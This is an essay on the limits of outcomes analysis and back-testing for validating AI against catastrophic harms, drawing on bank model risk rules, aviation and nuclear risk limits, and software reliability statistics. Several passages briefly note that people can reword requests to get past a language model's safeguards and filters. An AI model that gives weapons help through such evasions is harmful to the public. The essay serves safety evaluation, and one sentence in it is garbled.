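# Why outcomes analysis cannot validate AI against harms that must never occur

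## How banks validate models and why they need outcomes

Model validation is an independent check of whether a quantitative model is good enough for how its owner uses it. Banks do a lot of it, and their supervisors have regulated parts of it since the 1990s. One of the main tools is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened.

Comparing a model's forecasts with outcomes requires failures to count. A bank can tolerate a few, because it can absorb a trading loss larger than the forecast and keep operating. But even one occurrence of some harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) would be unacceptable, so nobody can wait to count failures before deciding whether a system is safe. Validation against these harms therefore has to do without the checks that banks base on outcomes.

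### Models, model risk and the validator

A bank's models turn data into numbers that people act on. A credit model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. A market risk model uses a trading portfolio and recent prices to estimate how much the bank could lose tomorrow. For fifteen years, US banks used the definition of a model in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7. It defines a model as any quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs can be expert judgement, as long as the output is a number.

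Model risk is the potential for bad consequences when people base decisions on wrong or misused model outputs. The agencies distinguished two causes. The model may contain an error, anywhere from its theory to its data or code, or the bank may use a sound model outside the setting it was built for. For example, a bank might keep using a loan-default model fitted to years of rising house prices after prices start to fall.

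A validator looks for both. The Federal Reserve and OCC generally wanted validators to have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the result. Validators read the documentation, question the assumptions, test the model with extreme inputs, compare it with alternatives, and compare its forecasts with what happened. They then write a validation opinion on what the bank may use the model for and under which conditions, and sometimes they refuse to approve it.

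The idea behind all this is effective challenge, which is critical analysis by competent, objective people who can find a model's flaws and have the standing to get them fixed.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative AI and limits model risk to adverse *financial* consequences, a limit the 2011 definition did not have. It is explicitly advisory, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that rescinded the 2011 version, confirms that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The revised guidance keeps the three components of validation.

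A model is conceptually sound if its design, assumptions and data are fit for its purpose. In 2011 the agencies asked validators to review the evidence for each modelling choice, compare the model with rival theories, and check whether small changes to the inputs caused large changes in the outputs. In 2026 they acknowledged that for some models, examining the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures (which show which inputs drive an output) or comparing the model with others.

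Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected after release, when products, clients or markets change. In the 2011 version, one of the more telling signals was the override, in which staff replaced the model's answer with their own. If overrides are frequent or keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding.

The remaining component is outcomes analysis. Its best-known form is back-testing, which compares past forecasts with what happened over a fixed period. The two texts differ on whether testing during development counts as outcomes analysis, which matters for AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that the period must not be one the developers used to build the model, and that good performance on data set aside during development could not replace a back-test. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now count testing during development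 as a form of outcomes analysis. However, their definition still requires a comparison with corresponding real-world outcomes, so a test result without such an outcome does not qualify under either text.

### One back-test, worked through

Banks that trade securities forecast a daily loss figure called value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is \$10 million, the bank expects to lose more than \$10 million on only 1% of trading days. A day with a larger loss is called an exceedance (regulators say "exception").

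The standard test comes from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on international bank rules. Each day the bank records its VaR for the next day. The next day it calculates the profit or loss on the portfolio as it stood at the time of the forecast, and counts an exceedance if the loss was larger than the VaR. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should produce about $250 \times 0.01 = 2.5$ exceedances.

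Chance affects the number of exceedances, so the committee defined three zones. Zero to four exceedances fall in the green zone and raise no concern by themselves. Five to nine fall in the yellow zone (amber in the current rules) and could come from a good model or a bad one. Ten or more fall in the red zone, and supervisors presume the model is faulty.

How well does this sort good models from bad? If each day is independent of the others and the true probability of an exceedance is $p$, the chance of a green result is

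$$P(K \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{250-k}.$$

For a correct model, $p = 0.01$, and the five terms are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%, which add up to 89.2%. The sum is 43.9% when $p = 0.02$ and 12.8% when $p = 0.03$. These figures match the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Subtracting entries in the committee's table gives the probabilities for the other two zones.

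| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | True rate 1% (correct model) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model whose loss figure is exceeded twice as often as it should be still gets a green result in 44 years out of 100, and at three times the proper rate it passes in about one year in eight. The error is also sizeable in money. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a loss figure that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%.

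The Basel Committee knew that the test was weak but preferred a limited test with clear rules to a standard of pure judgement. No single cut-off accepts all the good models and rejects all the bad ones, so the test has three zones, and a bank in the yellow zone has to show that its model is sound to avoid a penalty. The penalty is a higher requirement for capital, the bank's own funds that absorb losses. In the 1996 version, the supervisor set the requirement by multiplying VaR by three, and penalised banks by raising the multiplier in steps, up to four in the red zone.

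### What the test depends on

Outcomes analysis misses many bad models even here, in about the most favourable setting there is. It works as well as it does because the events are frequent, somebody records the outcome, the model is stable, and the bank can survive the losses while it learns.

Frequency is the easiest requirement to overlook. The test concerns losses expected on one trading day in 100, which are unpleasant but ordinary. Suppose a bank tried to back-test a loss that it expected on one trading day in 10,000, or once in forty years. A correct model would have a 97.5% chance of showing no exceedances in 250 days. If the true rate were ten times higher than the model predicted, the chance would still be 78%. In most years, the validator would see no exceedances with either model.

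A trading bank also knows its result by the next day and knows which forecast to compare it with. Defining the outcome still took work. For example, fee income can hide a faulty risk model if the bank leaves it in the daily profit figure. The current rule, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, counts a day as an exceedance if that day's VaR or profit-and-loss figure is unavailable, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data.

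By a stable model I-versus-world distinctions aside, bankers need something simple: the 250 days must all be evidence about the same thing.

The calculation above assumes independent draws with one fixed probability. If the bank rebuilds the model halfway through, the first half of the record describes a model that is no longer in use, which is why the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted material changes validated again. If market behavior shifts, a single cause produces a cluster of exceedances. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that such a shift could, very rarely, push an accurate model into the red zone.

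That happened on a large scale in March 2020. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceedances at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter of that year, an average of 6.3 each. With roughly 60 trading days in a quarter, correct 99% models would have produced five or six across all nine banks. The banks survived the losses on those days, which came to about \$6.3 billion measured on unchanged portfolios.

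The analysts could use the 57 failures to trace losses to lines of business and to check whether a better model would have had fewer. Credit was involved in 50 of the exceedances and interest rates in 32. A standard statistical model that re-estimates market volatility every day, applied to a simple mix of shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds, had six exceedances over the same quarter, close to the banks' own average. Abboud and colleagues concluded that the market was mainly responsible, though they noted that banks tend to set VaR cautiously, which may have kept the count down. Regulators did not count the exceedances of 6 to 27 March, which spared the banks a \$3.3 billion rise in capital requirements. The banks more than made up the losses through trading within the day.

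### A harm that does not meet the conditions

Suppose a developer offers a language model, a system that writes text in reply to requests, to millions of people. One of them wants to build a weapon that could kill thousands but lacks some of the necessary skill. The harm would be the system giving this person enough help to get past a point where the project would otherwise have stalled. This is a catastrophic harm, meaning one so severe that a single occurrence is unacceptable.

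A VaR model produces a forecast every day, but a language model produces text, which contains no estimate of how often the system will help somebody towards a weapon. People have to supply that forecast by claiming that the probability of such help stays below a tolerated rate, which is the highest probability of the harm, per year or per use, that a decision-maker will accept. The validator would then back-test that claim. This is acceptable in principle, since banks also validate estimates that rest on expert judgement, but the conditions for back-testing are hard to meet.

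No decision-maker would accept a rate that allowed 2.5 of these harms a year. At any rate they might accept, the expected count over the system's whole period of use is far below one. The validator should therefore expect to see none if the claimed rate is correct, and may well see none even if the true rate is ten times higher.

Outcomes are only partly recorded. An attack would be hard to overlook, but the AI's help might sit in a conversation that nobody read or recognised as help. The user might need a year to act on it, or give up, or get arrested on an unrelated charge. The Basel rule for gaps would count every conversation with an unknown outcome as a failure, which would be absurd because nearly all of them have one. People who cite a clean record, meaning a period or set of tests in which nobody observed the harm, rely on the opposite convention, which counts an unknown outcome as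 a pass.

It is also doubtful that conditions stay stable enough for past outcomes to predict future ones. Developers often replace language models and change the safeguards between releases, so the record of outcomes keeps restarting. A person who wants a weapon can also reword a request until it gets past the safeguards, then share the wording with others, so a year without incident is weak evidence about the following week.

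These gaps are all matters of degree, and a developer could narrow them by reading more conversations, freezing a version for longer, or pooling its records with those of other companies. Each step would improve the count of failures. But for a harm that must never occur, the first failure counted would be the event that validation is meant to prevent. Banks can survive the losses they count. A bank that lands in the yellow zone holds more capital, repairs the model and counts again next year. Capital can cover financial losses, but it can't make up for mass deaths, and correcting the model afterward can't reverse them.

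In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC foresaw that a bank might lack the data for a back-test. They asked the bank in that case to tell senior management, pay more attention to the model's limitations, and make up for the uncertainty with other controls. For models with long forecast horizons, they recommended early-warning measures that start soon after release, to complement a back-test that the bank should still carry out once enough time has passed. With the weapon harm, it is never acceptable to wait for failures to show whether the early warnings worked.

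## Turning "must never occur" into a claim that can be tested

A validator can't test the sentence "this system must never help anyone build a weapon" because it is a demand, and validation needs a claim that could turn out to be false. To turn the demand into such a claim, the validator has to define the harm precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. The validator also has to specify the exposure, meaning the number of uses, hours or years over which the harm could happen, and ask a decision-maker what rate to tolerate. People tend to resist the last step because any rate above zero sounds like permission.

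### Zero as a probability and "never" as a rule

Suppose a developer claims that the probability of the harm is exactly zero, and testers send the model a million queries without seeing it. If the true probability were one in a trillion per query, they would still have had a 99.9999% chance of seeing no harm, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. A larger test that also found no harm would only lower the plausible upper limit on the probability. Theory can't establish that the probability is zero either. An engineer might prove that the harm is impossible as long as nobody tampers with the safeguards, but then the probability of harm depends on the probability of tampering.

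Nuclear regulators don't require zero risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) explains that people generally see an activity as safe when they judge its risks to be acceptable.

"Never" does make sense as an instruction to people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, uses it this way. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer must assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and must design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. An inspector can check this on the drawings before anyone flies. (The FAA allows narrow exceptions, for example when the physics of a failure is so implausible that it agrees the failure will never happen.)

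An AI developer could adopt a similar rule, such as never releasing a model if someone could get dangerous help from it by breaking a single safeguard. A validator could check whether the developer had followed the rule. But two safeguards can fail together, so the rule leaves some probability of harm, and someone still has to decide how much is tolerable. The FAA requires both the design rule and a very low probability for each catastrophic failure.

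### Rates that other fields tolerate

That probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. It applies to each "failure condition", such as losing all control of the rudder. The FAA counts a condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people.

The figure comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all such faults together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

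$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The FAA does not treat the result as a goal for accident rates, and a manufacturer that meets the number still fails if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The number began as a guess, and the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way turned out to be acceptably safe in service. A validator of the weapon claim can't count on outcomes to confirm a guess in the same way.

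The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living near a plant already face. Deaths are hard to calculate, so the NRC mostly uses the frequencies of two events instead. One is core damage, in which the reactor core overheats and the fuel is badly damaged. The other is a large release of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

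The NRC uses guideline values of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release. They matter most when a plant's owner asks to change something. If the change adds less than one in a million to the yearly core damage frequency, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the total. It considers an increase of up to one in 100,000 only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000, and it would not normally consider a larger increase. The NRC calls these boundaries indicative and says it deliberately blurred them to keep its discretion.

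Other regulators have chosen very different numbers, so a validator has no standard figure to adopt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of acceptable yearly probabilities for an accident that kills 1,000 people. British regulators accepted one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss environment office wanted one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

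### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Legislators have done more to define the harm than to set a rate for it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than \$1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* groups these kinds as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous crime, and loss of control.

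This settles several questions a validator would otherwise have to argue about, such as how many victims there must be and whether to add up small incidents. It leaves open how probable a risk must be to be "material". Developers must publish how they approach these risks, but according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose. A developer could therefore comply without stating a tolerated rate.

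European rules leave the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks, but gives no figure for either. Developers who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

The California wording is also broad about causes, because a model can "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues suggest at least asking whether the harm would have occurred without the model, and counting only the increase in risk that the model causes. That requires a baseline, and the right one isn't obvious. If a developer compares its model with a world where competitors already offer similar help, the increase looks small, and every developer can use the same excuse.

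For the weapon example, a usable claim might read, "Over the next 12 months, there is a less than 1% chance that this release gives someone help that proves necessary for an attack that kills more than 50 people." A validator can question every part of that claim. For example, the 12-month limit is a problem because a weapon may take several years to build, so the wording has to cover help given this year that leads to deaths later.

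### From a yearly chance to a rate per query

The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows what a yearly limit means for a system that people use constantly. Say the model answers a billion queries a day, or $N = 3.65 \times 10^{11}$ a year. If each query has probability $p$ of causing the harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harm in the year is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx Np.$$

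Keeping this below 0.01 requires

$$p < \frac{0.01}{3.65 \times 10^{11}} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-14},$$

or about 2.7 in 100 trillion. The limit is still sufficient if the queries are not independent, because the chance of at least one harm can't exceed $Np$ when $p$ is the average over all queries. Testing at random, query by query, has no hope of confirming a rate that low.

The rate per query is numerically tens of thousands of times lower than the aviation limit, which is per flight hour, because there are so many queries. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year, with one failure condition exactly at the FAA's limit, also has a 1% chance per year of that failure. 100 reactors at the NRC's guideline for core damage would together have the same yearly chance of core damage.

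The same 1% therefore gives very different limits depending on what the validator counts:

| Unit | Number per year | Highest tolerated probability per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 365 billion | 2.7 in 100 trillion |
| Attacker | 1,000 (assumed) | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deployment | 3 (assumed) | about 1 in 300 |
| Year | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Queries are a poor unit for the limit, even though developers can count them, because nearly all come from people who want help with recipes or spreadsheets and have practically no chance of causing the harm. If this harmless traffic doubled, the limit per query would halve, although the danger had not changed. The average also doesn't show the risk from the few queries that matter. If 1,000 attackers sent 1,000 queries each, the limit for their queries would be one in 100 million.

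A limit per attacker is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows how many attackers there are. If there were ten instead of 1,000, each could have a one in 1,000 chance of success.

Counting deployments makes more sense if attackers tend to succeed or fail together, as they would if they shared a wording that gets past the safeguards. The validator then mainly needs to know whether the release has such a weakness, and a billion harmless answers provide little evidence about that.

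A yearly limit avoids all of this, but the risk accumulates over time. A 1% chance every year comes to 9.6% over ten years, and five developers with 1% each have a combined chance of 4.9% a year, if their risks are independent. Risk also adds up across scenarios when each has its own limit. US regulators used to limit the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a decision-maker tolerates a total risk of 1% for AI catastrophes, the limit for the weapon scenario must be lower than 1%.

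The validator also has to distinguish between giving help and the attack itself. If one in ten people who got the help went on to carry out an attack, a 1% limit on attacks would allow roughly ten times as much help as a 1% limit on help. A limit on attacks would also make the claim depend on an estimate of how often attackers fail, which the developer is poorly placed to make.

### Whether to set a number at all

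Koessler and colleagues use the term "risk threshold" for a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. They favour such thresholds for AI and also set out the case against them.

Their main argument for a number is that it limits the harm to society directly, while a limit on a model's abilities may restrict abilities that turn out to be harmless. Writing the number down in advance also makes it harder to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A developer can also use the number to compare different dangers, for instance by holding cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same expected number of deaths. Most developers currently rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Without a risk estimate behind them, these thresholds can be strict for one danger and lax for another.

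Sceptics reply that the estimates are too poor to decide anything. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about who might attack. A company that wants to release a model can also pick convenient assumptions and get a low estimate that looks rigorous.

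Koessler and colleagues partly answer this last worry by proposing that different assessors estimate each step of an attack and that regulators check the result. Some critics also object that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose makers can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues would address that by limiting the threshold to certain effects, such as single events that cause large-scale harm. They largely agree with the sceptics about the quality of the estimates. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding, so that risk estimates inform decisions without determining them.

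Experience with reactors supports that caution. An older NRC study of five plants warned readers to be careful with core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the calculations might leave things out. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that calculated frequencies of major accidents were well below what a simple count of past accidents implied. Siu and colleagues wrote their report partly because an NRC commissioner thought that count oversimplified the matter. The NRC still never bases a decision on risk figures alone, and reactor analysts have a record of past accidents, even if they disagree about what it shows.

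The sceptics seem right that a number shouldn't decide a release by itself. If careful analysts put the yearly chance of the weapon harm anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in ten, a 1% limit falls within that range, so their estimates can't show whether the risk is below the limit. But without a limit, we couldn't tell whether the range was good enough. A range entirely below 1% would be useful, however wide it was.

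Developers have been slow to state limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the text let them use model capabilities instead of risk estimates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 22% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had listed "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", including "widespread economic damage", without saying how much damage that meant or what probability of it was tolerable. The assessors asked for a probability and a severity for each danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly proposes that, at a minimum, several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.

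Someone other than the validator should choose the rate. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to do it, because the choice weighs lives against benefits for people who have no say in the company. If nobody has set a rate, the validator can still report the lowest one the evidence supports, and the decision-maker can judge whether it is low enough.

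## What a record without failures can prove

The lowest rate that a clean record supports follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system has run for $n$ years without causing the harm, and each year carried the same probability $p$ of the harm, independently of the others. The chance of a record that clean is $(1-p)^n$. For an upper limit on $p$, the validator looks for the value at which such a record would have been a lucky escape, and statisticians usually draw that line at a 5% chance:

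$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ clean years, the validator can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. If $p$ were $3/n$ or higher, the chance of a record this clean would have been less than 5%. The 95% is not the probability that $p$ is below $3/n$, which also depends on what the validator had reason to believe before seeing the record.

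The illustrative claim about the weapon harm had a limit of 1% a year. A clean record alone would need to last 299 years to support that limit by the exact formula, or 300 by the rule of three. Ten clean years support an upper limit no lower than 26%, and one clean year no lower than 95%.

Counting the model's 365 billion queries a year instead does not help. With so many queries, the upper limit per query is tiny, but so is the tolerated probability per query.

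| Unit | Clean units in one year | Upper limit the record supports | Tolerated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 365 billion | 820 in 100 trillion | 2.7 in 100 trillion |
| Attacker | 1,000 (assumed) | 300 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deployment | 3 (assumed) | 63% | about 0.3% |
| Year | 1 | 95% | 1% |

For queries and attackers, the upper limit is about 300 times the tolerated probability. One is 3 divided by the number of units and the other is 0.01 divided by the same number, so a different unit can't close the gap. However many queries stay clean, the rule of three leaves room for an average of three harms in the next equally large batch. (Banks run into the same arithmetic with loan portfolios in which nobody has defaulted.)

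### Telling a safe system from a less safe one

A validator may only want to know which of two estimates is right, rather than to set an upper limit. Suppose the developer puts the yearly probability of the harm at 1 in 1,000, and a critic puts it at 1 in 100. Ten years without the harm have probability $0.999^{10} = 0.990$ if the developer is right and $0.99^{10} = 0.904$ if the critic is. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the record should multiply the odds in favor of the developer's estimate by 1.1. A validator who began at 50:50 should move to about 52:48. A ratio of 20 would require about 330 years without the harm.

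A failure would be much more informative, but validation is meant to prevent failures. Exactly one harm in ten years has a probability of about 1% on the developer's figure and 9% on the critic's, so observing one would multiply the odds in favour of the critic's figure by about nine.

Ten years without a failure can rule out high failure rates. If the yearly probability of failure were 50%, such a record would occur in only about one in 1,000 ten-year periods. But the record does little to distinguish one low rate from another, and both the developer's figure and the critic's are low.

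### How long engineers would have to test

Software engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft and protect reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. A tester would wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

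A test that stops at the first failure is also poor. With the usual settings, it would accept a computer ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of that error to a few percent, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli thought that few projects could afford more than ten test systems, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. They also found one type of program that could pass in a reasonable time. If a program receives one input a day in real use but needs only a tenth of a second to process it, testers could work through enough inputs in 1.3 years. However, testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it, and faster computers don't help much with that. In the weapon example, they would have to decide whether an answer would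 have got somebody past a difficulty in a project that may last years.

### Fixing faults and extrapolating

Engineers normally fix the faults they find during testing and then continue, so the program should improve, and a reliability-growth model estimates how quickly. It fits a curve to the failures so far and extends it to estimate the program's failure rate after the latest fix. If this worked at very low failure rates, engineers wouldn't need to observe the full period of failure-free operation.

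Butler and Finelli tried it on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the rate required of the flight computer, about three failures per quadrillion inputs. The line predicts that engineers would reach that rate after removing 23 faults. But the later faults cause failures so rarely that the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates also assume that the trend in half a dozen points continues over another eleven orders of magnitude.

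*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same slowdown in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

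A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse it could be than the original. Testing can give confidence in a fix only if the repaired program runs for a long time without failures, and the growth model was meant to avoid such long tests. An AI developer who blocks harmful prompts one after another has a similar problem. The blocked prompts are probably the ones that were easy to find, and each patch changes the system.

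### Separate versions that fail together

Hardware engineers build very reliable systems from mediocre parts by installing several of each and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Some software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams each write the same program.

Suppose three versions each make an error once in a million runs, and the computer uses the majority answer. If the errors are independent, two versions go wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, and the engineers would only need to measure error rates of one in a million. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

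The researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of a program and found many more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another reason, which applies even if the teams share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard and the next version is more likely to fail on it too.

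Testing can't show that versions fail independently at the failure rates that matter. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

A developer may place a separate filter behind a model that already refuses dangerous requests. If each misses one such request in 1,000, the two together will miss more than the one in a million you get by multiplying their rates, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model is more likely than others to get past the filter.

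### What prior belief can add

A validator judges a system by its record and by what they know about who built it and how. Bayesian statistics can combine the two. The validator first states how probable each failure rate seems (the prior), then uses the record to update these probabilities.

Littlewood and Strigini started with a validator who has no useful prior knowledge, which they represented by giving every failure rate the same weight. After a clean period of length $t_0$, the chance that the system also gets through a further period $t$ without failing is

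$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Ten clean years therefore give a 50% chance of ten more. For a 99% chance that next year will be clean, the validator would already need 99 clean years. They admitted that this prior is rather unrealistic, since people usually know something about a system beforehand. So they asked what an observer would have to believe before a short test to be satisfied by its result. In their example, the observer requires a 50% chance that the system will survive a million hours, and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One prior that just meets this requirement after the test already put the chance at 46% before it, so the clean test added four percentage points.

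A strong prior belief that a system meets its requirement needs its own evidence. A developer might point to a good track record, but if all of a team's last ten products met the requirement, a validator with no other information should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. It could also be hard to find out whether those ten products met it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good development process with a test without failures supports a modestly stronger claim than either alone.

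The aviation software guidelines of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that a program met one. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft therefore did not cover software errors, and certifiers relied on good engineering practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection could not rely on that software alone.

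### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people have beliefs that detailed. If the validator fills the gaps with a convenient curve, its shape can determine the answer, particularly when there are no failures in the data. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs the validator can defend. The result is the least favourable one given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

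Say the validator is 90% sure before release, for good reasons, that the yearly probability of the weapon harm is at most 0.1%. The decision-maker wants 95% confidence that it is below 1%. To find the worst case, put the whole 90% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate it allows, where a clean record is least likely. Then put the other 10% just above 1%, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. After $n$ clean years, the confidence that the claim is true is at least

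$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.999^n}{0.9 \times 0.999^n + 0.1 \times 0.99^n}.$$

After ten years without a failure, the validator's confidence rises to 90.8%, less than one point above where it started. Reaching 95% takes 83 years. That is far less than 299 years, but almost all of the reduction comes from the prior belief. A validator who started only 10% sure would need about 570 years. No record, however long, would support a limit below 0.1%, because the validator stated no belief about lower rates.

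The method mainly protects against hidden optimism. The validator can't use it to check whether the 90% is justified, and in this example the conclusion depends almost entirely on that.

### Self-driving cars, where the miles accumulate

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because people do allow their outcomes to accumulate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show they are safe. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Showing that its rate was 20% lower, with deaths occurring along the way, would take about 5 billion miles. Strigini (2021) noted that he and Littlewood had made the general point in 1993.

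Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) redid the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is only 10% sure at the start needs 476 million. The conservative method therefore doesn't always require more testing than the classical one.

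Ten years after the RAND calculation, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has nearly driven the distance it calculated. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons with human drivers covered 7.1 million miles in 2024 and 56.7 million in 2025. It also points out that such comparisons are possible only for companies that publish their mileage.

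For injuries, this is proper outcomes analysis. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had 58. The company compiles these numbers itself and adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries, but an independent study also found that Waymo crashed less often. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund, examined 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. The exception was Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

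Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. It also isn't clear whether Waymo's record on deaths is clean. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car and was thrown into the road. The Dallas crash happened in August, after the period that the 271 million miles cover.

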